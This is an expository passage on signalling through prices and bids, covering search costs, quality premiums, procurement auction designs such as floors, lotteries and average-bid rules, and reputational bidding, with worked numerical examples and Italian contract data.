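Customers often have to spend time to learn a second seller's price. Peter Diamond showed in 1971 that even if this takes very little time, every seller can end up charging the monopoly price. If all sellers charge the same price, nobody looks further, so each can raise its price without losing a customer, as long as the increase is slightly less than what a customer would pay to avoid looking.

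Heinsalu's 2018 paper shows that hidden quality can undo this when better sellers have lower costs. Each customer sees one of two sellers' prices for free and can pay a small cost to see the other. The result comes about as follows:

1. A capable seller cuts its price to show that it is capable, as in the single-shop example.
2. A customer who sees a price typical of a less capable seller now has a reason to look further, because the other seller may be both better and cheaper.
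3. Less capable sellers must compete for customers who have seen both prices, so they cut theirs almost to cost.
4. Capable sellers go slightly lower again, to a price that a less capable seller would make no profit by copying.

If a job costs a less capable seller 4 and prices move in steps of 0.01, less capable sellers charge 4.01 and capable ones charge 4.00, so the 0.01 difference fully reveals a seller's type. A less capable seller with the same cost but no competitors would charge 5. But when good quality costs more to provide, Heinsalu's later paper notes that hidden quality and costly search together push prices above the monopoly level.

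In the posted-price market of Albrecht and colleagues, buyers see all the prices but may fail to meet a seller. Sellers with better goods are more willing to accept the longer wait that a higher price brings, because an unsold good is worth more to them. When quality comes in a few separate grades, the only equilibrium is a separating one. If the grades are far enough apart, better sellers can charge what they would charge if buyers could see quality. If the grades are close, better sellers have to charge more than that. But pooling equilibria exist in a related model that Albrecht and colleagues describe, where sellers choose their quality and all value unsold goods equally.

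A low price can also signal low costs. In *Introductory Price as a Signal of Cost* (1987), customers would have to pay to find out a shop's current price, so they use its introductory price to judge its costs and therefore what it is likely to charge next time. Shops respond with introductory sales. Customers learn from a sale that the shop has low costs, but what they can conclude about its quality depends on how cost and quality are related.

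### A price that gives a reason to do good work

A high price can accompany good work even if all sellers are the same type, so that there is no type to reveal. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, studied identical sellers who choose on each job whether to do good or poor work. Customers find out afterwards, tell one another, and never again pay a cheat the price of good work. A seller will do good work only if its future profits are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating, so the price must include a premium over cost.

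Rasmusen and Perri (2001), in *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality*, give a simple formula for a version of this model. Let r be the interest rate over the time between one sale and the next. In the two-seller example, with good work costing 60 and poor work 20, an honest seller's profits are worth (P − 60)/r today. A cheat earns (P − 20)/(1 + r) once and nothing afterwards. Setting these equal gives:

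P = (1 + r) × 60 − r × 20 = 60 + 40r

If r is 10%, the price must be at least 64. At that price, honest profits of 4 per job and a single gain of 44 from cheating are both worth 40 today. If sales are further apart, r is larger, so the premium must be larger too. Sellers of openly poor work would compete its price down to 20, and buying it would leave the buyer 20 better off. The buyer will therefore pay no more than 80 for good work, so the arrangement fails if r is above 50%.

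Any seller charging 64 has something to lose by cheating, so the premium doesn't sort sellers by type. Buyers have reason to distrust a price of 62, because any seller charging it would do better to cheat. A newcomer therefore can't win customers by undercutting, and the premium survives competition. Klein and Leffler argued that sellers instead compete it away by spending on things that would be worthless if the business failed, such as expensive signs and carpets cut to fit one particular shop. They also noted that the premium doesn't prevent cheating if everyone knows when the seller will stop trading. The seller would cheat on the last job, so buyers wouldn't pay the premium for it. With no future profits to protect, the seller would also cheat on the job before, and so on back to the first.

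Rasmusen and Perri object that a buyer has to know the seller's costs to tell whether a price includes enough of a premium. Klein and Leffler had partly conceded this, writing that a higher price may reflect a larger premium or just inefficient production. Suppose poor work costs every seller 20, but good work costs some sellers 70 and others less. At a price of 64, the high-cost sellers would lose money on good work, so they do poor work, collect 64 once and disappear. They would do good work only at 75 or more. A buyer who can't tell the two kinds of seller apart doesn't know whether 64 will buy good work.

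In Rasmusen and Perri's solution, efficient sellers first spend money conspicuously on something they can't resell. Here they have to spend 44, the profit a cheat would make on its one sale at 64. Inefficient sellers then stay out, so price and spending together now reveal the seller's type. But the spending uses up everything an efficient seller would have earned. If poor work cost inefficient sellers 30 instead of 20, spending 34 would deter them, and efficient sellers would keep a profit worth about 9.

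Buyers need less information under this solution than in Klein and Leffler's model, because they don't have to know the particular seller's costs. But they still need to know what good and poor work cost an efficient seller and what poor work costs an inefficient one, because those three numbers determine how much spending is enough. They must also be able to see that the seller can't recover the money. A storefront that the seller could sublet next month is much weaker evidence than a sign with the seller's name on it.

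## What a low bid says about a supplier

In a *reverse auction*, a buyer describes a job, suppliers bid to do it, and the lowest bid wins. Governments buy much of their road building this way. In a first-price auction the winner receives its own bid, and in a second-price auction it receives the second-lowest bid. What a buyer can infer from a low bid depends on why the supplier can afford to make it. The supplier may be skilled and quick, use cheap materials, or have so little to lose that it can gamble on the job being easy.

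### The same two bids in two trades

Suppose two suppliers compete for a job. Each knows only its own cost, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. In a first-price auction, each supplier bids halfway between its cost and 1. To see why, suppose the rival bids this way. A bid of b then wins if the rival's cost is above 2b − 1, which has a probability of 2(1 − b). A supplier with cost c therefore expects to earn

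2(1 − b)(b − c)

which is largest at b = (1 + c)/2.

Each cost leads to a different bid, so this is a separating equilibrium. A buyer who receives bids of 0.6 and 0.8 can work out that the suppliers' costs are 0.2 and 0.6.

As with posted prices, how those costs relate to the value of the work depends on the trade. Suppose a supplier with cost c does work worth 2 − c to the buyer in a trade where skill lowers cost, and 4c − 2c² in a trade where quality raises cost.

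| | Bid of 0.6 | Bid of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's cost | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Value of the work if skill lowers cost | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Buyer's gain after paying the bid | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Value of the work if quality raises cost | 0.72 | 1.68 |
| Buyer's gain after paying the bid | 0.12 | 0.88 |

If skill lowers cost, the lowest bidder also does the best work. If quality raises cost, the buyer hires a supplier from whom it gains 0.12 and turns away one from whom it would gain 0.88. The buyer can identify the better supplier from the bids, but the auction rules still require it to hire the worse one.

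The buyer can't solve this by announcing that it will take the higher bid, because low-cost suppliers would then bid high too. Under the incentive conditions described earlier, a rule based only on bids and payments can at best give better, higher-cost suppliers the same chance of winning as everyone else.

The buyer also cannot always use its judgment after seeing the bids. Nicola Persico, an economist at Northwestern University, points out in Kellogg Insight's *How to Award Contracts When You’re Concerned about Quality* (2024) that anti-corruption rules often require governments to take the lowest bid.

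### Bidders with little to lose

A supplier usually bids before it knows what the job will cost. Decarolis (2013, *Awarding Price, Contract Performance and Bids Screening*) credits Spulber (1990, *Auctions and Contract Enforcement*) with arguing that not knowing the cost is the main difference between auctions for contracts and auctions for goods. This uncertainty matters because a supplier that finds the job too expensive may abandon it.

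Suppose a building job costs any supplier 60 if the ground is firm and 120 if it is soft, with equal odds of each. A solid firm, which will finish the job either way, has an expected cost of 90 and can't bid less without expecting a loss. A fragile firm that owns only 10 will walk away if the ground is soft, because it can't lose more than it has. If it bids b, it earns b − 60 half the time and loses 10 the other half, so it breaks even at 70.

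| What the firm would lose by walking away | Lowest bid at which it breaks even | Finishes at that price if the ground is soft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | No |
| 10 | 70 | No |
| 20 | 80 | No |
| 30 or more | 90 | Yes |

These firms are equally good at the work and have the same costs, so a bid of 70 shows only that the firm has little to lose.

The low bid may not save the buyer money. Suppose one firm that owns 10 bids against several solid ones. It can win by bidding just under 90. If the ground is firm, the buyer pays about 90. If it is soft, the firm walks away, and the buyer seizes its 10 and pays another supplier 120. The buyer pays 100 on average, although a solid firm would have done the job for 90, and the extra 10 is the fragile firm's profit. If several such firms compete the price down to 70, the buyer pays 90 on average, so a bid 20 lower than a solid firm's saves nothing. Any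 cost of delay or litigation then leaves the buyer worse off than hiring a solid firm would have.

In *Limited Liability and Mechanism Design in Procurement*, Burguet, Ganuza and Hauk (2009) proved that the problem goes beyond ordinary auctions. In their model, all firms face the same uncertain cost and differ only in their assets, which the buyer can't observe. Under any incentive-compatible rule without payments to or from losing bidders, a firm with fewer assets is at least as likely to win as one with more, however expensive bankruptcy is for the buyer. This is because a poorer firm is better protected against a bad outcome at any given price, so if a richer firm would accept a lower price for a better chance of winning, a poorer one would too. Burguet and colleagues cite figures showing that more than 80,000 American contractors went bankrupt between 1990 and 1997, leaving unfinished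 projects with liabilities of over $21 billion.

Zheng's *High Bids and Broke Winners* (2001) analyzes the same problem in an auction where the bidders are buying, so the dangerous bid is the highest one. The item turns out to be worth either a fixed sum or nothing, and a winner who defaults loses its whole budget. If borrowing is cheap enough, the bidders with the smallest budgets bid the most. If it is expensive, the bidders with the largest budgets win, because poorer ones would have to pay interest on more of their bid.

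Zheng uses this model to explain the US government's 1996 "C-block" sale of radio frequencies, in which winners could pay in installments at low interest. The winning bids came to $10.2 billion, almost three times as much per consumer as in earlier sales, but few of the winners paid. When the government re-auctioned the returned licenses, it raised only about $400 million.

Tougher liability rules can make the selection worse. Suppose a new law adds 40 to the cost of building on soft ground. A solid firm now needs 110 to break even, but the firm that owns 10 still needs only 70, because it would walk away if the ground were soft anyway. Even if building on firm ground cost it 30 more than it cost the solid firm, it could still bid lower. Ganuza calls this a "liability curse", since firms that are both less solvent and less efficient become more likely to win. A bond that the firm forfeits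 on default addresses the cause more directly, because it gives the firm something to lose.

### Drawing lots

When low bids come from low-quality suppliers, a buyer may do better by not letting suppliers compete on price. Manelli and Vincent (1995), in *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms*, worked out when a buyer who can't observe quality should use an auction and when it should instead make suppliers take-it-or-leave-it offers one at a time. They concluded that auctions are often inefficient for procurement and that a sequence of offers is often the best the buyer can do.

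Suppose again that there are two suppliers, each equally likely to have any cost from 0 to 1, and that each extra unit of cost adds k to the value of the work. The buyer wants the job done, whichever supplier does it.

1. In an auction, the winner's cost averages 1/3 and the buyer pays 2/3 on average.
2. The buyer could instead offer a price of 1 to a supplier chosen at random, who would always accept. The winner's cost then averages 1/2.
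3. Compared with the auction, the lottery raises the price by 1/3 and the winner's average cost by 1/6. The work is therefore worth k/6 more.
4. The buyer gains from the lottery if k/6 is more than 1/3, so k must be more than 2.

If k is above 2, no other rule based on bids and payments does better than the lottery. If it is below 2, an auction is best for the buyer.

A government that cared about the total value created, and not about how much of it went to suppliers, would switch to the lottery at a lower k. Compared with the auction, the lottery adds 1/6 to the cost of the work and k/6 to its value, so it creates more value net of cost whenever k is above 1. When k is between 1 and 2, the buyer prefers the auction even though it tends to hire the supplier whose work is worth less net of cost, because competition saves the buyer more on the price than the buyer loses in the value of the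 work.

### A floor under the bids

In the trade where a supplier with cost c does work worth 4c − 2c², value rises almost four times as fast as cost when c is near 0, twice as fast when c is 1/2, and hardly at all when c is near 1. This suggests choosing at random among low-cost suppliers and by price among high-cost ones.

*Optimal Procurement with Quality Concerns* (Lopomo, Persico and Villa, 2022) proposes the *lowball lottery auction*, a second-price auction with a floor price and, if the buyer wants one, a maximum price. Suppliers with costs below the floor bid the floor. If several do so, the buyer picks one at random and pays it the floor price. Other suppliers bid their costs. The buyer doesn't reject suppliers for having low costs, but a cost below the floor gives a supplier no advantage over others who bid the floor.

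In Lopomo and colleagues' two-supplier example, work from a supplier with cost c is worth 4c − 2c² to the buyer, and the best floor is 3/4. With that floor, the buyer gains about 0.37 on average, compared with 0.33 in an ordinary second-price auction or a lottery at a price of 1. The floor affects the winner or the price only when both suppliers' costs are below 3/4, which happens nine times in sixteen. In those cases, the buyer in the ordinary auction pays 0.50 on average for work worth 0.81, a gain of 0.31. With the floor, the buyer pays 0.75 for work worth 1.13 on average, a gain of 0.38.

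The floor is at 3/4 rather than 1/2 because a supplier just above the floor has a worse chance of winning than those below it. To find the best floor, start with what it costs the buyer to hire suppliers of cost c slightly more often. Besides paying c, the buyer has to pay more to cheaper suppliers, because otherwise they would bid as if their cost were c. When costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this extra payment is another c. A supplier with cost c is therefore worth

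4c − 2c² − 2c = 2c − 2c²

to the buyer. With a floor at 1/2, a supplier just above it would be worth 0.50, while those below it would be worth 0.33 on average. The buyer should raise the floor so that the supplier just above gets the same chance as the others. This stops paying when a supplier at the floor, p, is worth exactly as much as the average supplier below it:

2p − 2p² = p − 2p²/3, so p = 3/4

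More competition makes an ordinary auction worse in this trade, because with more bidders the lowest cost is likely to be nearer to 0, where the work is poor.

| Number of suppliers | Buyer's gain, ordinary auction | Buyer's gain, lottery at a price of 1 | Buyer's gain, floor at 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

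Lopomo and colleagues proved that the best floor doesn't depend on the number of bidders, and that extra bidders help a buyer who uses it. In this example, they only raise the gain from 0.368 to 0.375. A buyer who prefers to pay winners their own bids can get the same result with a minimum bid, but the right minimum depends on the number of bidders.

To set the floor, the buyer must know how value varies with cost. *Can Lotteries Improve Procurement Outcomes?* (Estache, Foucart and Serebrisky, 2025) describes a cruder rule that doesn't require this knowledge, the third-price lottery. The buyer picks one of the two lowest bidders at random and pays it the third-lowest bid. With three suppliers in the same trade, the buyer would gain 0.35, more than in an ordinary auction but less than with the floor.

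Estache and colleagues warn that lotteries leave suppliers with more profit than auctions do, which can be politically awkward, and that these results assume bidders don't collude. A minimum price may make collusion harder, because it limits how far a cartel can underbid a disloyal member to punish it. But a lottery makes disloyalty less rewarding, since a firm that undercuts the cartel may still lose the draw.

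A price floor is the wrong remedy if low bidders are financially fragile rather than bad at the work. In the building example, the firm that owns 10 would finish the job on soft ground if the price were at least 110, so its reliability depends on both its type and the price. According to Lopomo and colleagues, the best rule in models of this kind is to choose at random among only the firms that never default, which are the highest bidders. A price cap can achieve this but a floor can't, and Burguet and colleagues concluded that a floor is never optimal in their model. A buyer therefore has to know why firms bid low before choosing a remedy.

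### Banning bids in the middle

A floor helps most when quality rises fastest among the cheapest suppliers, but in some trades it rises fastest among the most expensive ones. In an example from Zhang, a machine can cost its supplier anything from 0 to 1, and costlier machines last longer. A machine that costs nothing to supply is worth 0.75 to the buyer, one that costs 0.346 is worth 1.02, and one that costs 1 is worth 3.03. Price competition in this example does little harm among the cheap suppliers but a lot among the expensive ones.

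With two suppliers, the buyer's best rule is to allow only bids up to 0.346 or exactly 1. Suppliers with costs above 0.346 then have to bid 1, and if both suppliers bid 1, the buyer picks one at random. The buyer gains 0.448 on average, compared with 0.413 in a second-price auction and 0.394 in a lottery. In this example, adding a floor price to the second-price auction doesn't increase the buyer's gain.

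The gap between the permitted bids gives suppliers a new incentive to undercut. Suppose a supplier has a cost of 0.5 and its rival bids 1. If the supplier also bids 1, it has an even chance of earning 0.5, so its expected profit is 0.25. Under ordinary second-price rules, it could instead bid 0.346, win for certain and receive the rival's bid of 1, for a profit of 0.5. Zhang's rule removes this incentive by reducing the payment in such cases to 0.673, the midpoint of the two bids. Undercutting would then earn the supplier only 0.173, so it bids 1.

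Zhang proved that, under mild conditions, an auction with banned intervals like these is the best rule for a buyer who can't observe quality. The other rules are special cases of it. An ordinary auction bans nothing below the maximum price, a lowball lottery auction bans bids below the floor, and a lottery allows bids at only one price.

In the machine example, a bid below 0.346 still reveals the supplier's cost exactly, but a bid of 1 reveals only that the cost is above 0.346. The buyer loses nothing by restricting the bids and giving up this information, because it couldn't have used the information to favor the better supplier.

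### Why average-bid auctions do badly

Many governments try to avoid suspiciously low bids by awarding the contract to a bid near the average. In *Comparing Public Procurement Auctions*, Decarolis (2018) found such rules, or rules that automatically reject low bids, in Chile, China, Colombia, Italy, Japan, Peru, Switzerland and Taiwan, and in two American agencies.

In the simplest version, the bid closest to the average wins and the winner receives its own bid. If three or more suppliers bid the same amount, none of them gains by bidding anything else, because a different bid would be further from the average and lose. The suppliers can settle on almost any common bid, including the highest the buyer allows. Each such outcome is a pooling equilibrium, so the buyer learns nothing about any supplier's costs and in effect draws the winner at random.

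Italy used a more complicated version:

1. Set aside the highest and lowest tenth of the bids.
2. Calculate the average of the rest.
3. Take the remaining bids below that average and calculate their average, which becomes the threshold.
4. Award the contract to the first bid above the threshold.

Decarolis proved that, without collusion, the only equilibrium under these rules is for everyone to bid the maximum price. If all suppliers bid some lower amount, one could switch to the maximum and win at that price. Step 1 would exclude its bid from the averages, but the bid would still be the first above the threshold.

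An average-bid auction reduces the risk of default, because fragile firms are no more likely to win than others and the winner receives a high price. A lowball lottery auction also chooses at random among cheap suppliers, but the buyer sets the floor price, whereas bidders in an average-bid auction settle on the price among themselves. In the trade where work is worth 4c − 2c², the buyer gains 0.33 if all the bidders bid 1, and less if the rules let them settle on a higher price.

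Decarolis compared 892 average-bid auctions with 338 first-price auctions for road works in northern Italy. Suppliers there bid a percentage discount from the maximum price.

| | Average-bid auctions | First-price auctions |
|---|---|---|
| Winning discount | 14% | 31% |
| Number of bids | 56 | 9 |
| Gap between the winning discount and the next smaller one | 0.5 points | 4.9 points |

Average-bid auctions attracted six times as many bidders but produced less than half the discount. The bids were also very close together, as one would expect if each supplier were guessing the others' bids. A buyer can learn more about a supplier's guess than about its costs from such a bid.

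The rule also encourages collusion, because a group that submits several bids can move the average. A case uncovered in Turin involved 95 firms. Allowing for collusion and the larger number of bidders, Decarolis estimated that average-bid auctions fail to select the lowest bidder two thirds of the time and that the winners' production costs are one sixth higher than in first-price auctions.

### What happened when the lowest bid won

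After the collusion case, the municipality and the county of Turin switched to first-price auctions in 2003. Other Italian administrations had to keep using average-bid auctions until 2006, so Decarolis's earlier study could compare changes in Turin with changes in similar places.

| Change after the switch | Municipality of Turin | County of Turin |
|---|---|---|
| Winning discount, as a share of the maximum price | Up 13 points | Up 8 points |
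| Cost overruns, as a share of the maximum price | Up 6 points | Up about a third as much, not statistically significant |
| Delays, as a share of the contract period | Up 28 points | Up about a third as much, not statistically significant |
| Time taken to award the contract | Up 24 to 34 days | Up 35 to 59 days |

In the municipality, overruns cancelled out between a third and a half of the initial saving, before counting the delays. The county saved less on price, but its contractors' performance worsened less. It also took longer to award each contract, which Decarolis reads as a sign that its engineers checked low bids more carefully. Italian administrations using first-price auctions can ask a low bidder to justify its price, and they rejected the lowest bid about 10% of the time. Two administrations are too few to show that the checking caused the difference, and counties generally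 had smaller overruns and delays than municipalities anyway.

Performance got worse when the lowest bid won, but this doesn't prove that low bidders were worse suppliers. The same firms may have performed worse because they were earning less, or the winners may have been those who underestimated the cost. The lowest bidders may also have been the firms that found it easiest to renegotiate. Unlike the fragile firm in the building example, no contractor in Decarolis's later data defaulted. But suppliers asked for more money, and more than half of the contracts ended up costing the government more than the agreed price.

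A study by Cameron, which Decarolis cites, found a similar pattern in 93 long-term contracts to supply electricity in five American states. Awarding contracts to the lowest bidder at auction raised the probability of a breach by 50% compared with negotiation.

Lopomo and colleagues used the Italian data to estimate how much a floor price would have been worth. They had an estimate of how suppliers' costs varied and records of the winners' delays and overruns, but nothing that linked a supplier's cost to its performance, so they assumed a link of strength ξ (xi). With probability ξ, a supplier's cost fully determines its performance, and the suppliers with the lowest costs have the longest delays and largest overruns. Otherwise, a supplier's performance is a random draw from the recorded delays and overruns.

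If ξ is 1, meaning that low costs fully explain poor performance, the best floor price raises the government's gain by 15% compared with a first-price auction. If ξ is about 0.5, the increase is about 2.5%. If ξ is 0, cheap suppliers perform as well as expensive ones, and the government does best without a floor. The construction reproduces the recorded delays and overruns for any value of ξ, so the correct value can't be determined from those records. Lopomo and colleagues also had to choose how much a delay or an overrun costs the government, and they present the exercise as an illustration rather than as policy advice.

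All these rules assume that the buyer can judge suppliers only by their bids. A buyer that keeps records of suppliers' performance can favor the better ones directly. *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues, 2023) studies a buyer that switched from judging bids on price alone to also scoring suppliers' past performance. Suppliers met 25% of the audited safety and quality standards before the change and 90% after it, at virtually no extra cost to the buyer.

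## Bids placed to impress an audience

The suppliers described so far bid only to win the contract, but other people often see the bids too. *Signalling in auctions* (Bos, Gomez-Martinez and colleagues, 2021) notes that EU rules require public buyers to publish payment information when they award a contract. Rivals, investors and future customers can use those figures to judge the winner, and a firm that expects this may bid differently.

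Most of the theory is about auctions in which bidders are buying something, such as a patent licence or a painting. The highest bid wins, and a high bid suggests that the bidder is strong.

### How bids inflate

*Bidding for the Future* (Goeree, 2000) analyzes bidders who compete for an advantage in later dealings, such as a patent that lowers production costs. The losers use the winning bid to judge how strong the winner now is. If the winner gains from looking strong, every bidder has a reason to bid more than usual.

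Suppose two firms bid for a licence in a first-price auction, and the seller publishes the winning bid. The licence is worth v to a firm, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only the firm knows v. The winner's payoff is

v − p + w × m

where p is the payment, m is the observers' average estimate of v after seeing the bid, and w is how much the winner gains from each point of that estimate. The loser gets nothing. The equilibrium bid follows in four steps:

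1. A firm with value v can make the bid b(z) that a firm with value z would make. It then wins with probability z/100, and observers take its value to be z.
2. Its expected payoff is (z/100) × (v − b(z) + wz).
3. Honest bidding is best only if this is largest at z = v, which requires the slope of v × b(v) to be (1 + 2w)v.
4. Therefore b(v) = (1 + 2w)v/2.

Without an audience, w is 0 and a firm bids half its value. If w is 1/2, it bids its full value, so a firm with a value of 60 raises its bid from 30 to 60. Observers know that every firm inflates its bid, so they correctly infer from a bid of 60 that the firm's value is 60.

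The firm would do worse if it went back to its uninflated bid of 30. Observers would take its value to be 30, it would beat only rivals with values below 30, and its expected payoff would fall from 18 to 13.5.

Signalling accounts for only part of the increase. If observers could see v directly, winning would be worth 90 to this firm (60 for the licence and 30 for the reputation), and it would bid 45. It bids another 15 to convince observers that its value is 60. The seller collects this extra amount, so average revenue is 67 instead of the 50 it would be if observers knew the firms' values. Goeree likewise found that signalling lowers bidders' payoffs and raises revenue but doesn't change losers' profits, because losers infer the winner's information correctly.

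Bids rise further in a second-price auction if the seller publishes the winner's bid rather than the price it pays. A higher bid then improves the firm's reputation without raising its payment in any auction it would have won anyway. In the example, the firm bids 120 for a win worth 90. Average revenue is the same as in the first-price auction because the winner pays only the rival's bid. In Goeree's model of an open ascending auction, the winner keeps raising its own bid after the last rival has dropped out.

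An audience can also hold bids down. *Auctions with Signaling Concerns* (Bos and Truyts, 2017) describes an equilibrium in which every bidder bids 0. Suppose a bidder gains one point for each point of the observers' estimate of its value, whether it wins or loses, and observers assume that any positive bid comes from a bidder with a value of 0. If both bidders bid 0, each wins half the time and observers estimate its value at 50, so a bidder with value v expects v/2 + 50. If it bids 1 instead, it wins for certain but gets only v − 1, which is always less. This pooling equilibrium passes the intuitive criterion but fails D1. Bos and Truyts proved that only separating equilibria survive D1 if high values are no more common than low ones.

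### When it pays to look weak

*Optimal bid disclosure in patent license auctions under alternative modes of competition* (Fan, Jun and Wolfstetter, 2016) explains that whether a licence winner wants to look strong depends on how the firms compete afterwards. If firms choose how much to produce, a loser who thinks the winner's costs have fallen a lot expects it to produce more, and cuts its own output. This helps the winner, so firms inflate their bids. If firms choose prices, the same loser expects the winner to charge a low price and cuts its own price in response. This hurts the winner, so firms lower their bids to look weaker than they are. When the products are about halfway between unrelated and identical, the loser cuts its price by about 1.3 for each extra 10 of cost saving it infers.

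In the two-firm example, w is negative when a firm wants to look weak. If w is −1/4, a firm bids a quarter of its value. Observers can still work out the value by multiplying the bid by four.

If w is −1/2, the formula gives a bid of 0 for every firm, so observers can't learn anything from the bids. If w is lower still, stronger firms would have to bid less and win less often, although the licence is worth more to them. No such equilibrium exists, for the same reason that a higher-cost seller can't win more often than a lower-cost one. The incentives to win and to look weak conflict most for strong firms, because they gain the most from winning but also win most often, and so have the most occasions to benefit from looking weak.

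Das Varma (2003) and Goeree both found that a separating equilibrium may not exist when bidders want to understate their strength. But one does exist in Fan and colleagues' model when firms compete on price, demand is linear, and every possible cost saving is equally likely. The firms shade their bids, and observers can still infer their costs.

The audience's expectations can also determine whether bidders bid too much or too little. In an example from *Reputational Bidding*, by Giovannoni and Makris, managers bid for a licence using private estimates of its worth, and better managers make more accurate estimates. If the market already believes the licence is valuable, a high estimate makes the manager look competent, so managers bid too much. If the market is pessimistic, a high estimate looks like a mistake, so they bid too little. Giovannoni and Makris suggest, but don't test, that this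 effect could explain high bids in telecommunications auctions, which others have attributed to bidders' excessive optimism.

### What the seller publishes

A firm's reputation matters even when it loses the auction. Suppose each of the two firms gains half a point for each point of the observers' estimate of its value, whether it wins or loses. The equilibrium bids in a first-price auction then depend on what the seller publishes.

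| What observers see | Bid of a firm with value v | Seller's average revenue | Average estimate of a firm with value 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's name | v/2 + 17 | 50 | 33 |
| Winner's name and winning bid | 7v/8 | 58 | 25 |
| Winner's name and losing bid | v/8 + 75 | 83 | 0 |
| All bids | v/2 + 50 | 83 | 0 |

If the firms didn't care about observers, they would bid v/2 and the seller would earn 33. In every row, the audience raises the seller's revenue by 50 minus the figure in the last column. *Auctions with signaling bidders* (Bos and Pollrich, 2025) explains why. Disclosure leaves the average estimate at 50, so bidders as a group can't gain from it. The seller can extract the difference between that average and the weakest bidder's reputation. The worse the weakest bidder looks, the more the others pay to avoid looking like it. Bos and Pollrich proved that revenue is highest under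 any rule that lets observers tell who bid and who stayed away.

Giovannoni and Makris compared the same four rules more generally. When bidders want to look strong, publishing the highest losing bid earns more than publishing the winning bid, because weak bidders are more likely to come second than first and so have more reason to exaggerate. A seller who publishes only the price reveals the winning bid in a first-price auction but the highest losing bid in a second-price auction. The second-price auction therefore earns more, although the two formats usually earn the same.

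They also give an example in which publishing only the winner's name earns slightly more than publishing every bid, 0.438 against 0.433. That result seems to rest on an error. In their calculation, the observers' estimates of the winner and the loser average 0.062, but Bayes' rule requires them to average 0.05, the prior mean. With consistent beliefs, publishing only the name earns 0.40.

Publishing all the bids can destroy separation when there are more bidders. With three firms instead of two, a firm with a low value almost never wins, so it can bid high for show at almost no risk. To stop firms from imitating one another, a firm with a value of 10 would have to bid 507 and one with a value of 100 would have to bid 117, which contradicts the assumption that stronger firms bid more. Separation returns if losers also pay their bids. Bos, Gomez-Martinez and colleagues calculate that the seller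 would then earn 125 on average from an object worth at most 100 to any firm.

Fan and colleagues found that an innovator selling a patent licence should never commit to always publishing the winning bid, even when this would make firms inflate their bids. In their model, what the loser knows also changes the profit from using the licence, whereas Giovannoni and Makris treat reputation as a reward added to a fixed value.

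The audience is sometimes the seller, who may go on working with the winner, as a franchisor does with a franchisee. *Optimal linear-payment auction design with aftermarket collaboration* (Wang, Wang and Xu, 2026) finds that the best auction for such a seller fully reveals the winner's type before the two sides choose how much effort to put in.

### Public payments that reveal almost nothing

A seller may want observers to learn only the winner's name but have to publish the payments. In an ordinary first-price auction, the published payment would reveal the winner's value. *Signaling via Money* (Bos and Pollrich, October 2026) proves that a seller who publishes payments can still get as close as desired to any outcome achievable with hidden ones.

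Their method separates the payment that observers usually see from the payment that gives firms a reason to be honest. In the auction that reveals only the winner's name, a firm with a value of 80 pays 45.3 on average, counting the times it loses and pays nothing. A firm with a value of 40 pays 14.7. The public version could work like this:

1. The firms report their values privately, and the one with the higher value wins.
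2. In 99 auctions out of 100, the winner pays 50, whatever it reported. Observers learn who won and nothing else.
3. In the remaining auction, each firm instead pays or receives an adjustment that depends on its own report. The adjustment brings its average payment back to the original figure.

The firm with a value of 80 would pay 573 in the rare case, and the firm with a value of 40 would receive 513. These payments expose the firms' values, but so rarely that they hardly affect the incentive to report honestly. The seller can make exposure even rarer, but the adjustments then grow in proportion, and would exceed 5,000 if exposure happened in one auction in a thousand.

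Few firms would accept such a gamble over a licence worth at most 100, and a firm with limited assets couldn't pay. If no payment could exceed 100 and the usual payment stayed at 50, adjustments would have to occur in at least a third of auctions. A better choice of usual payment would lower that share, but not to zero. Bos and Pollrich say that what bounded payments can achieve in general is an open question. In their auction, honest reporting is also only approximately the best strategy, since a firm might still gain a tiny amount by lying.

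The theorem therefore shows that publishing payments doesn't by itself force a seller to reveal the bidders' types, though payments in ordinary auctions are still just as revealing.

### Reading a published bid

An outsider first needs to know whose bid the published price is. In a second-price auction, the price is the runner-up's bid, which only sets a lower limit on the winner's value. If the two firms in the table bid in a second-price auction and the seller published the payment, a price of 85 would mean that the loser's value was 40 and the winner's could be anything from 40 to 100.

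The outsider also needs to know what the bidder hoped to gain from being seen. The same reasoning applies in reverse to suppliers, since a strong supplier has low costs and bids low. Suppose the winning bid is 0.8 in the earlier first-price reverse auction, where two suppliers have costs between 0 and 1.

| What the winner gains from its reputation | Bid of a supplier with cost c | Cost behind a bid of 0.8 |
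|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1 + c)/2 | 0.6 |
| 0.05 for each 0.1 by which it looks cheaper | c | 0.8 |
| 0.025 for each 0.1 by which it looks costlier | (3 + c)/4 | 0.2 |

A supplier might want to appear to have low costs to impress investors, or high costs so that the next buyer doesn't bargain its price down. An outsider who doesn't know which motive the supplier has can't tell from the bid whether its costs are among the lowest in the market or the highest.

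It is easier to rank suppliers by cost than to estimate their costs. In all three rows, a lower bid means a lower cost, so an outsider who sees several bids from the same auction can rank the bidders without knowing their motive, as long as they all share it. If their motives differ, the ranking can be wrong. For example, a start-up that needs to impress investors may underbid an established firm whose costs are lower.

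People may also draw weaker conclusions from bids than the theory assumes. *Signaling in Auctions* (Bos, Gomez-Martinez and colleagues, 2017) reports a laboratory experiment in which three participants bid for an object worth up to 100 points to each of them, and a fourth, the observer, guessed their values. When observers saw what the winner paid in a first-price auction, they estimated the winner's value to be 23 points above a loser's on average, compared with 37.5 points in equilibrium.

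## Penalties, tests and repeat business as support for a price

A high price is harder for a less capable seller to imitate if sellers lose money when their work goes wrong, because that seller's work goes wrong more often.

### A bond forfeited on failure

Suppose in the two-seller example a capable seller's work succeeds 90% of the time and a less capable seller's 60% of the time. Sellers can post a bond of F, which goes to charity if the work fails. Buyers pay 100 to a seller who posts the bond and 40 to one who doesn't.

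By posting the bond, a less capable seller raises its price by 60 but loses F four times in ten. It has no reason to imitate if

0.4F ≥ 60, so F ≥ 150

A capable seller loses the bond only one time in ten, so it can afford a bond of up to 400. With a bond of 150, it loses 15 on average and still earns 25, compared with 10 in the pool.

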